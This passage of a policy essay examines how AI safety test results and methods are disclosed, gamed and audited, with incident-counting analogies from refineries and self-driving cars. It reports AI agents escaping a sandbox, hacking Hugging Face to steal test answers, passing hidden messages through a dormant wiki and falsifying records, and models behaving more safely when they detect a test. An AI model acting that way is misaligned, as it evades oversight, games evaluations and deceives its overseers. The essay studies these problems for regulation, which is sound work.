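These limits apply only to attacks like those the testers tried, so "no failures in 100 attempts" means very little without a description of the attacks. If all 100 were variations on one trick, the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle another. Real attackers also keep looking until they find an attack that works, rather than picking attacks at random. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

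### What STREAM covers, and how developers scored

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 as a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover:

- the capability and threat that the test concerns, the results that would rule a danger in or out, and an example question with its answer;
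- the number and type of questions, how the testers scored them and wrote the grading criteria, who or what did the grading, and how well graders agreed;
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation techniques;
- the average or maximum score, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions;
- who the human comparison group were, how they performed and how the testers got their best work, or why there was no such group and what the company used instead;
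- the company's overall conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, predictions about future models, the time allowed for studying the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Developers can leave hazardous details out of the public version if they give those details to an independent third party that vouches for them.

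In the standard's sample answer on thresholds, a company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert laboratory skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work. A reader who sees only the score won't know that the test is good at ruling out this dangerous skill but bad at confirming it.

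Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard existed. For most of the evaluations, two analysts graded separately before all three authors settled the grades together. The companies had a chance to object. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one benchmark and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 reached at most 11 of 23 on any benchmark, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19.

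Between them, the three reports at least partly satisfied 16 of 23 criteria, so each company could improve a lot by copying the others. But no report gave an example question, fully described how testers elicited the model's abilities, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Readers therefore couldn't judge how hard the testers had tried to elicit those abilities.

These grades come with some caveats. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write STREAM, some of the grading was a matter of judgement, and three reports are a small sample. They also think reporting has become more detailed over time. A more basic limitation is that STREAM grades the report, not the test, so a company could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test. That would still be useful, because an expert reading the report could see what was wrong.

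### How much detail, and for what kind of claim

Regulators don't have to publish everything they collect, and they can ask for different amounts of detail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of information about a company's internal tests. The levels were meant for outside evaluators, but they would work for regulators too.

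At the minimal level of disclosure, the company only makes assertions about its tests, sometimes as yes-or-no answers. For example, OpenAI once assured METR, which evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The substantial level adds a description of the methods, the sample size, confidence intervals and the share of possible cases that the test covers. At the comprehensive level, evaluators get full internal reports, including thresholds, along with red-teaming transcripts and analyses of how well the safeguards work.

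A company could comply with California's law while staying close to the minimal level, as in the earlier two-sentence summary of a study with novices. The EU's Model Report reaches at least the substantial level. The difference matters because a reader who is told only that a model passed can't work out the 3% limit above, which depends on the number of attempts. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that fuller records might reveal hazardous information, such as details of particular pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards. They suggest redacting what isn't central to the results and using confidentiality agreements.

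*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposes that the weight given to a safety claim depend on how much of the evidence others can examine. Researchers submitting papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would list each safety claim and the materials needed to check it. If they published the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, the claim would carry full weight. If publication were too risky, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the materials, and the claim would carry somewhat less weight. If that were also impossible, the researchers could mention the result as context but could not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release.

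A regulator could adopt the last rule without forcing anyone to publish anything. A company that refused to show its protocol for the novice study could still report that the study took place, but it couldn't cite the study as proof that the model fell below its biological threshold. The rule would probably work less well in law than at a conference, because NeurIPS can reject a paper, while an agency under the current state laws cannot stop a release on the grounds that the evidence is weak.

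### What readers can reconstruct from a 2026 system card

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. One of its main conclusions is that the model does not reach CB-2, the company's threshold for a model that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The RNA test mentioned above was part of the evidence.

For that test, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied RNA sequences, each scored on a property the company did not name. The model had to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

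A reader can reconstruct much of this test. Anthropic ran the final version of the model eight times, with a graphics processor and a budget of two hours and one million tokens. The human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours, and Dyno graded the model and the humans by the same rubric. The sequences were unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Anthropic also defined two benchmarks of "notable capability". A model passes the first if its average beats 75% of the human participants, and the second if it beats the best of them.

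Mythos 5.1 passed the first benchmark on both prediction and design, and on prediction it also beat the 90th-percentile human score. One of its eight runs beat the best human at prediction. If Anthropic had reported only that run, it could have claimed that the model outperformed all 57 people at prediction.

Nobody outside Anthropic and Dyno can repeat the test without the sequences, which the companies have a good reason to keep private. The chart of results also leaves out runs that scored below the human median. A reader can count the missing runs but can't see how far below the median they scored.

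The card also doesn't show how the score would change with a bigger token budget. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post, raises this as a possible sign of weak elicitation. The post prices the model's tokens at $50 and a researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Money is a crude way to compare a person's effort with a model's, but publishing scores at several budgets, as the post recommends, would show whether the limit mattered. The post still agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold.

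Readers will find it even harder to work out how the score affected the decision. Anthropic calls the RNA test "necessary but insufficient" as an early indicator, and its conclusion relies heavily on the judgement of experts who used the model. Two chemistry experts found the model's help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it zero out of four. With only three people, readers can't tell whose experience was typical. They also can't tell what RNA score, if any, would have changed the decision, because the two benchmarks are not the CB-2 threshold itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes the same complaint about the biological tests of the next model, released in November, though he agrees with Anthropic's decision there too.

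Anthropic is also inconsistent about which model it tested. In one passage the company writes that it ran all of these evaluations on the final version, and in another that the expert exercises and several automated scores relied on an earlier version without safeguards. The two accounts agree about the RNA test. The second is more detailed and probably right, in which case a reader who saw only the first would be wrong about which version the experts used.

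### Long reports and comparable results

The Mythos 5.1 card is more than 200 pages long, and critics of method disclosure can fairly ask who will read it. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many such cards, now concentrates on what is new in each. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of an earlier card, the reviewer also planned to gloss over what had changed little. If enthusiasts skip pages, busy officials will too. A law requiring a few results that anyone can compare might seem better.

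Test results are comparable only if the tests themselves are comparable. The same o3 model scored 59% on one version of the VCT and 44% on another, a bigger gap than the one between o3 and o1 on the harder version. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* advises officials that the documentation and independence behind a score usually matter more than the score. A regulator could make results comparable by having every company run an identical test, but that would mean prescribing the method.

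The complaint about length is mostly about format. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and found that many of their criteria take only a few sentences to answer. A regulator could require a short standard form for each test and ask for the long report only when someone disputes a result. Not everyone has to read the long report. One careful reader was enough to notice the few lines about time and tokens that led to the LessWrong objection to the RNA test.

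The claim that a score can't be interpreted without its method is therefore well supported. But this doesn't mean a law should require methods instead of scores, since even a perfect description of a test doesn't show how the model performed.

### The fields a regulator would need

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department, proposes that evaluators should at least give the purpose of a test, its method, the model and settings, and the limits on interpreting the results. Those headings are sensible but broad. For each test that a company relies on in a safety claim, a more useful form would include:

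- the danger in question and the decision that the result informed;
- the exact model version, the test date and the safeguards that were on;
- the number of tasks, the attempts at each, and how the company turned them into a score;
- the prompts, tools, time and computing budget, with scores at more than one budget;
- who or what graded the answers, and how often the grader was wrong;
- the results of every run, including the poor ones, with a margin of error;
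- who the human comparison group were, how many took part, and what time and help they had;
- the threshold, the date the company set it, and any later changes;
- any differences from the published test or from the company's previous report;
- what the test did not cover, what the company has withheld, and who has seen the withheld material.

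## How test scores are gamed, and how testing methods are

A company could fill in all those fields and still do little about the danger. The case for disclosing methods requires only that gaming disclosure this way be harder for companies than improving a number. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control what people do. A test score that tracks safety fairly well may therefore do so much less well once a release depends on it.

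### How rewarding a score can reduce safety

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a more exact account in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If effort on one task leaves less for the others, a bigger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect their students' curiosity and creative thinking. An employer who cares about the unmeasured tasks may do better to pay a flat wage.

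Suppose an AI company has ten engineers. It assigns x of them to making its model safer and the other 10 − x to tuning the model for a safety test. Safety is √x and the score is √(10 − x), so each extra engineer adds less than the one before. The company values each unit of safety at 3, for its own reasons, and gets a reward of w for each unit of score. It maximises 3√x + w√(10 − x) by choosing x so that x/(10 − x) = 9/w².

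| Reward for the score (w) | Engineers on safety (x) | Safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

A regulator who saw only the score would think the company had become three times safer, when its safety had fallen by two-thirds.

This is an extreme case, because safety work does nothing for the score. If safety work raised the score as much as tuning did, the score would be √x + √(10 − x), and the company would keep 6.4 engineers on safety even at the highest reward. A test therefore does much less damage when real improvements raise its score. The company might also hire more people instead of moving the ones it has.

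The same would happen if the regulator rewarded a well-written safety framework instead of a score.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

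Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when the versions are identical, because every score includes some luck. If 27 identical models each had a margin of error of 20 points either way, the best of them would on average score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. That gap is within the margin of error, so submitting the same model again can produce a higher score by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

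The researchers couldn't see Meta's private scores, so it is unclear how much this helped the company. Some of the gain may also be genuine, since a company that tries 27 versions may find a better one. The size of the effect is also unclear from the paper's simulations, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise.

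Chatbot Arena measures what users like, not safety, but a company could do the same with a jailbreak test. It could test ten versions, or one version ten times, and report only the lowest rate of successful jailbreaks. A law could expose this by requiring a list of every version and run rather than just the final rate. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions.

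### Tests whose answers have leaked

A model can also score well because its training data included the test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. This often happens by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of public text and many benchmarks are public.

SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 problems that require changing real open-source software. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and by early 2026 most leading developers were reporting scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting them and urged others to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives its reasons, including that every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview did this for one task when given only its ID.

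The benchmark also had faulty grading. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. These made up 16% of the whole benchmark. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions, for instance because the solution didn't use a function name that the instructions never mentioned. A model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains would probably have come largely from memory.

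The Decoder, a news site, pointed out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, since contamination can make rivals look better. But OpenAI included its own GPT-5.2 among the contaminated models. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later investigated that one too. Frontier models' scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The effect of contamination on safety depends on the test. In a test of dangerous abilities, it makes a model look more dangerous, so a company that acts on the score will be more cautious than it needs to be. When OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on a public test of writing attack code, OpenAI worried about contamination and built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, contamination makes the model look safer. The model may have learned to refuse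 the requests in the test without learning to refuse them when they are worded differently.

Sometimes the model itself searches for the answers. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) describes the incident and the dispute that followed.

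### Models that behave differently in tests

Evaluation awareness, or test awareness, is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers look for it in the model's internal activity and in its written reasoning, which may mention that a prompt looks like a test. A model that is more careful when it detects a test will look safer than it is, much as some diesel cars looked cleaner in emissions tests than on the road.

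Several studies link models' remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). Other researchers have changed how often a model complies with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being in a test. This is stronger evidence because it suggests that awareness of being tested causes some of the difference in behavior.

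peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial environment, and the author calls the results very tentative.

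Developers' own tests suggest that evaluation awareness is becoming more common. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found evidence that recognising a test had shaped one of the model's substantive choices, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). But cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, so readers don't know how to adjust the other results.

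OpenAI faced a similar problem with Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test that placed tempting security targets around a difficult task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Within days of publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

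### Ways to game a method

Companies can game testing methods too, often without writing anything false. Banks, for instance, have manipulated the internal models they use to calculate their own risks.

The simplest way to game a disclosure of testing methods is to search half-heartedly for the dangers that would delay a release, and then describe the search accurately. There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer doing this on purpose, though it would be hard to prove because honest mistakes can look the same from outside. OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, told reporters that the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

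A company can also test an early version of a model and then keep training it. The published test may be accurate in every detail but describe a model that nobody outside the company will use. Time pressure makes this more tempting. In 2025 there were reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, though its head of preparedness said automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder.

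A company can also narrow the threat model, the set of dangers its tests are meant to cover. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A company may have good reasons for dropping a danger, such as a lack of sound tests for it. But its tests then can't find that danger, however well it runs and describes them.

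Finally, a company can make its commitments vague or rewrite them when they become inconvenient. These problems are easier to study because the documents are public.

### How much safety frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process, with equal weight for each of the four areas. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one where it meets the highest standard. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

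Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a lot by adopting commitments that others had already made.

The frameworks were particularly weak at defining risk tolerance, on which every company scored below 25%. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Several companies also judged risk relative to their competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

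The scores were low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience. They also measure what companies promise rather than what they do. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its framework was more explicit, but another assessment that looked at the companies' wider conduct gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. All the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. If regulators rewarded companies for a high score on the 65 criteria, Goodhart's law would apply to that score as well.

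Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. The most suspicious example is xAI's framework. The draft had specific capability thresholds, and xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cybersecurity. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. Grok 4's results may have caused the change, or xAI may have decided that the thresholds were poor ones. Outsiders can't tell which without a public record of changes and the reasons for them.

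### The 2026 disputes over OpenAI's frameworks

California's law turned promises like these into legal duties in January 2026, and the first dispute came a month later. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its *Preparedness Framework* required. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity as a precaution, and Midas argued that the framework therefore also required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

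OpenAI replied that this protection was necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Midas could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework, but the framework was too unclear to settle the matter.

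A similar argument followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level, and several safety experts thought the models involved had reached it. But the wording of one test for that level includes attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Nolan quotes Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, acknowledging that the ones in this incident might not qualify. OpenAI didn't say whether the models met the threshold. On September 1 it declared Astra Critical and called it the first model at that level, so it had evidently not classified the models in the incident as Critical.

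Astra is also the best evidence that a framework can constrain a company. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and it slowed Astra's development as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. OpenAI applied the old threshold before changing anything and described the new approach as broader, which makes the timing look less suspicious.

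In May, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to meet legal requirements, while keeping the older one as the basis for its decisions. In the new document, OpenAI promised to assign each model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. In September, Midas pointed out that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. This accusation was easier to check than the one in February, because the promise was specific and anyone could look for the tiers.

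In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, brought under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If they are true, OpenAI's public account of its methods was wrong, and people found out because of the incident.

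### What method disclosure would reveal

Testing methods are harder to game than scores when a company has to give specifics, but they don't seem much harder to game when it can describe them in general terms. A careful reader can at least see that a promise is vague or a test is missing, but can't tell from a score how many attempts came before it.

Test awareness is hard to address through disclosure, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with ordinary users. Suppose a company truthfully discloses every prompt, setting and run behind a 7% cheating rate, and an auditor repeats the test and also gets 7%. If the model would cheat 34% of the time with ordinary users, the company has described its test accurately, but the result is misleading and repeating the test won't reveal the error.

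Companies could report how results change when they remove hints that the model is being tested, or when they suppress its awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity. Even that may not be enough, because total awareness can fall while the part that matters for safety stays the same. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) gives this warning, and distinguishes models' remarks about ability tests from their remarks about safety tests. Records of the model's behavior in real use would provide a separate check.

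| Kind of gaming | Would disclosing the method reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Publishing the best of many scores | Yes, if the company must list every version and run |
| Training on the test's questions | Partly; outsiders would need access to the training data or a fresh set of questions |
| Weak elicitation | Usually, if the company gives its prompts, tools and budgets and an expert reads them |
| Testing an early version | Yes, if the company identifies the tested and released versions and any training in between |
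| A narrow threat model | Partly; readers have to notice which dangers are missing |
| Vague commitments | Yes, but readers still won't know what the company will do |
| Rewriting a framework | Yes, if old versions stay public, though the motive may remain unclear |
| Describing a test or safeguard falsely | No; this takes an audit, a whistleblower or an incident |
| A model behaving differently in tests | Not reliably; even a complete and accurate description can accompany a misleading result |

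## What incident counts show about rare disasters

Counting incidents is a way to check safety without relying on a well-designed test. But the frontier AI laws mainly target disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost more than $1 billion. Such disasters are so rare that the count will probably stay at zero for years, however careless the companies are.

### Three quiet years

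If disasters happen at random at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt). If one disaster is expected every 20 years, λ is 0.05 and the chance of none in three years is e^(−0.15), or 86%. If one is expected every 200 years, the chance is 98.5%. A tenfold difference in the rate therefore makes little difference to the chance of seeing no disasters in three years.

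Suppose an official initially thinks these two rates are equally likely. After three years without a disaster, she should put the chance that the lower rate is right at 0.985 / (0.985 + 0.861), or about 53%. If the higher rate were right, it would take 60 years for the chance of seeing no disasters to fall to 5%, the standard used earlier for the 100 clean red-team attacks. By then developers would have replaced their models many times, so most of the record would describe systems no longer in use.

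She would learn much more from a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in three years is 13.9% at the higher rate and 1.5% at the lower, so seeing one would raise her confidence in the higher rate from 50% to 90%. But the law is supposed to prevent the disaster that would give her this evidence.

Counting smaller events, which happen often enough to analyse, can make up for the rarity of disasters only if both have the same causes.

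### Injuries and explosions at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, concluded in 2007 that managers who relied on the refinery's low injury rate did not get a true picture of how well the plant controlled the risk of fires and explosions. That same year, a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, similarly found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates at its five American refineries for evidence that its processes there were safe.

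Most workplace injuries are falls, cuts and strains, which a company can reduce with handrails, gloves and training. Preventing explosions depends on things like level gauges, vents and maintenance. An injury rate also counts a death as one case, like a cut that needs stitches, so the rate hardly changed when three workers died at Texas City in 2004.

An AI company could make the same mistake by tracking complaints about rude or inaccurate answers. If complaints fell by half, customers would be better off, but the drop would provide no evidence about whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

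Some small events at Texas City were more useful to count because they were near misses for the later explosion. The Board found that the same vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious earlier incidents, and that liquid had risen too high in the tower during most start-ups. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a standard for counting such events. Companies record leaks above certain sizes and the times when a safety system had to activate.

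The Board's report also shows a weakness in method disclosure. It described a "check the box" mentality, in which staff signed off on safety procedures they hadn't followed, so anyone who read BP's paperwork instead of its injury rate could still have thought the plant was safe.

### Under-reporting and exposure

Even a well-chosen count includes only the incidents that somebody notices. In the example below, one developer has twice as many incidents as the other but reports a quarter as many, because it looks for them less carefully.

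| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 50 | 100 |
| Share detected | 80% | 10% |
| Incidents reported | 40 | 10 |
| Hours of use by AI agents | 40 million | 5 million |
| Reported incidents per million hours | 1 | 2 |
| Actual incidents per million hours | 1.25 | 20 |

The lower rows add exposure, the amount of use during which incidents could happen. Dividing incident counts by exposure puts the two developers in the right order, but it makes B look only twice as dangerous per hour as A, when B is 16 times as dangerous.

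It is also unclear what incident counts should be divided by. A short chat and an agent's days of unsupervised work each count as one session, but the agent has many more chances to do damage. And a rate can fall while total harm rises. If a company halves its incidents per hour of use while hours of use grow tenfold, the public faces five times as many incidents.

Incident counts can also mislead when compared over time. If Developer B raised the share of incidents it detects from 10% to 60% and cut its incidents from 100 to 50, its reports would rise from 10 to 30. A regulator who punished high counts would then punish B even though it had become safer, and other developers would have a reason to monitor less.

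Outsiders can estimate how many incidents a company misses if they find incidents independently. Suppose Developer B knows of 10 incidents, outside researchers find 20, and two appear on both lists. B knew about two of the researchers' 20, or 10%. If B also knows about roughly 10% of all incidents, its list of 10 suggests a true total of about 100. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both lists contain mainly incidents that are easy to notice, but it is still better than the company's own total.

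AI companies do miss incidents. For two months in 2026, OpenAI agents passed messages to one another through a dormant German-language wiki, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts, which none of the existing monitoring had caught, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Researchers also revealed in September that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

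### California's disengagement reports

California has already tried to judge a new technology by a number that companies report themselves. Its Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their "disengagements" every year, meaning the times when the software failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Companies also reported their mileage, which gave the figures a measure of exposure that most AI incident counts lack.

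For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,219. Six events are too few to show that Baidu's cars were better, because Baidu's true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement.

Companies also had some say in which takeovers counted, and a mile on an empty road is easier than a mile in central San Francisco. The reports could make testing more dangerous, because a driver who knows that each takeover will count against the company has a reason to wait longer before grabbing the wheel. Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, argued in 2020 that the figures were no basis for judging whether a car was safe.

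Cruise's own figures were among the best in California. In October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. Companies can therefore manipulate incident reports too, though in this case there was video to check the report against.

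In April 2025 the Department proposed replacing the disengagement report with data on system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. Federal regulators had required reports of crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. These events are closer to harm than disengagements are, and a driver's caution affects them less. Crash rates can also be compared with those of human drivers. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

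Deaths are harder to assess. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. A large fleet can cover that distance in a few years. There is no comparable fleet for AI-assisted biological attacks, and no agreed unit to replace miles.

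### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented AI incident so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI ran them as agents with some safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet.

According to OpenAI's technical report, on July 8 agents began exploiting a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages, and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might have answers to the test, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into part of its systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200, of which 700 joined the attack.

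Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on July 16 and said it had told law enforcement, though it didn't yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, informed Hugging Face, and published an account the next day.

OpenAI had seen several warnings before then:

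- In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and getting internet access that they weren't allowed.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a run of the same cybersecurity test, but advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On July 5, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. They took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.

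OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, a day before agents found another way out. It has since acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The near misses came before the damage, as at Texas City, but a count of physical harm alone would have stayed at zero throughout.

### Who was told

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the case from a company blog post, according to Gao's (2026) article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

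His complaint may be inaccurate, because Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office, though they don't say whether it did so before publishing the blog post. Even if it did, the public and most legislators still had to rely on the post.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI had a duty to tell the AI Office. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but lawyers generally take that to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. The Act's duties generally apply only to models on the EU market, and the research model that did most of the damage was never for sale. Bastians and Herbosch think GPT-5.6 Sol is a more natural basis for the duty, but OpenAI released that model on July 9, after the incident had begun.

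The incident may not have been reportable in California either. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the state's definition will often not cover cases where a model escapes its test environment and commits a cyberattack but nobody is hurt. The law's deception category might apply, because some agents falsified records of what they had done. But OpenAI would then have had to judge whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A California executive order has since directed officials to recommend a definition that covers such cases.

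The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. It included Anthropic because one of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found the documents volunteered by the companies insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that by December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

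### The first official figures

Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have published an incident total by early December 2026. California's first annual summary isn't due until 2027. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed a report on the German wiki, but its spokesperson wouldn't say when, according to The Next Web. The date matters because companies have to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

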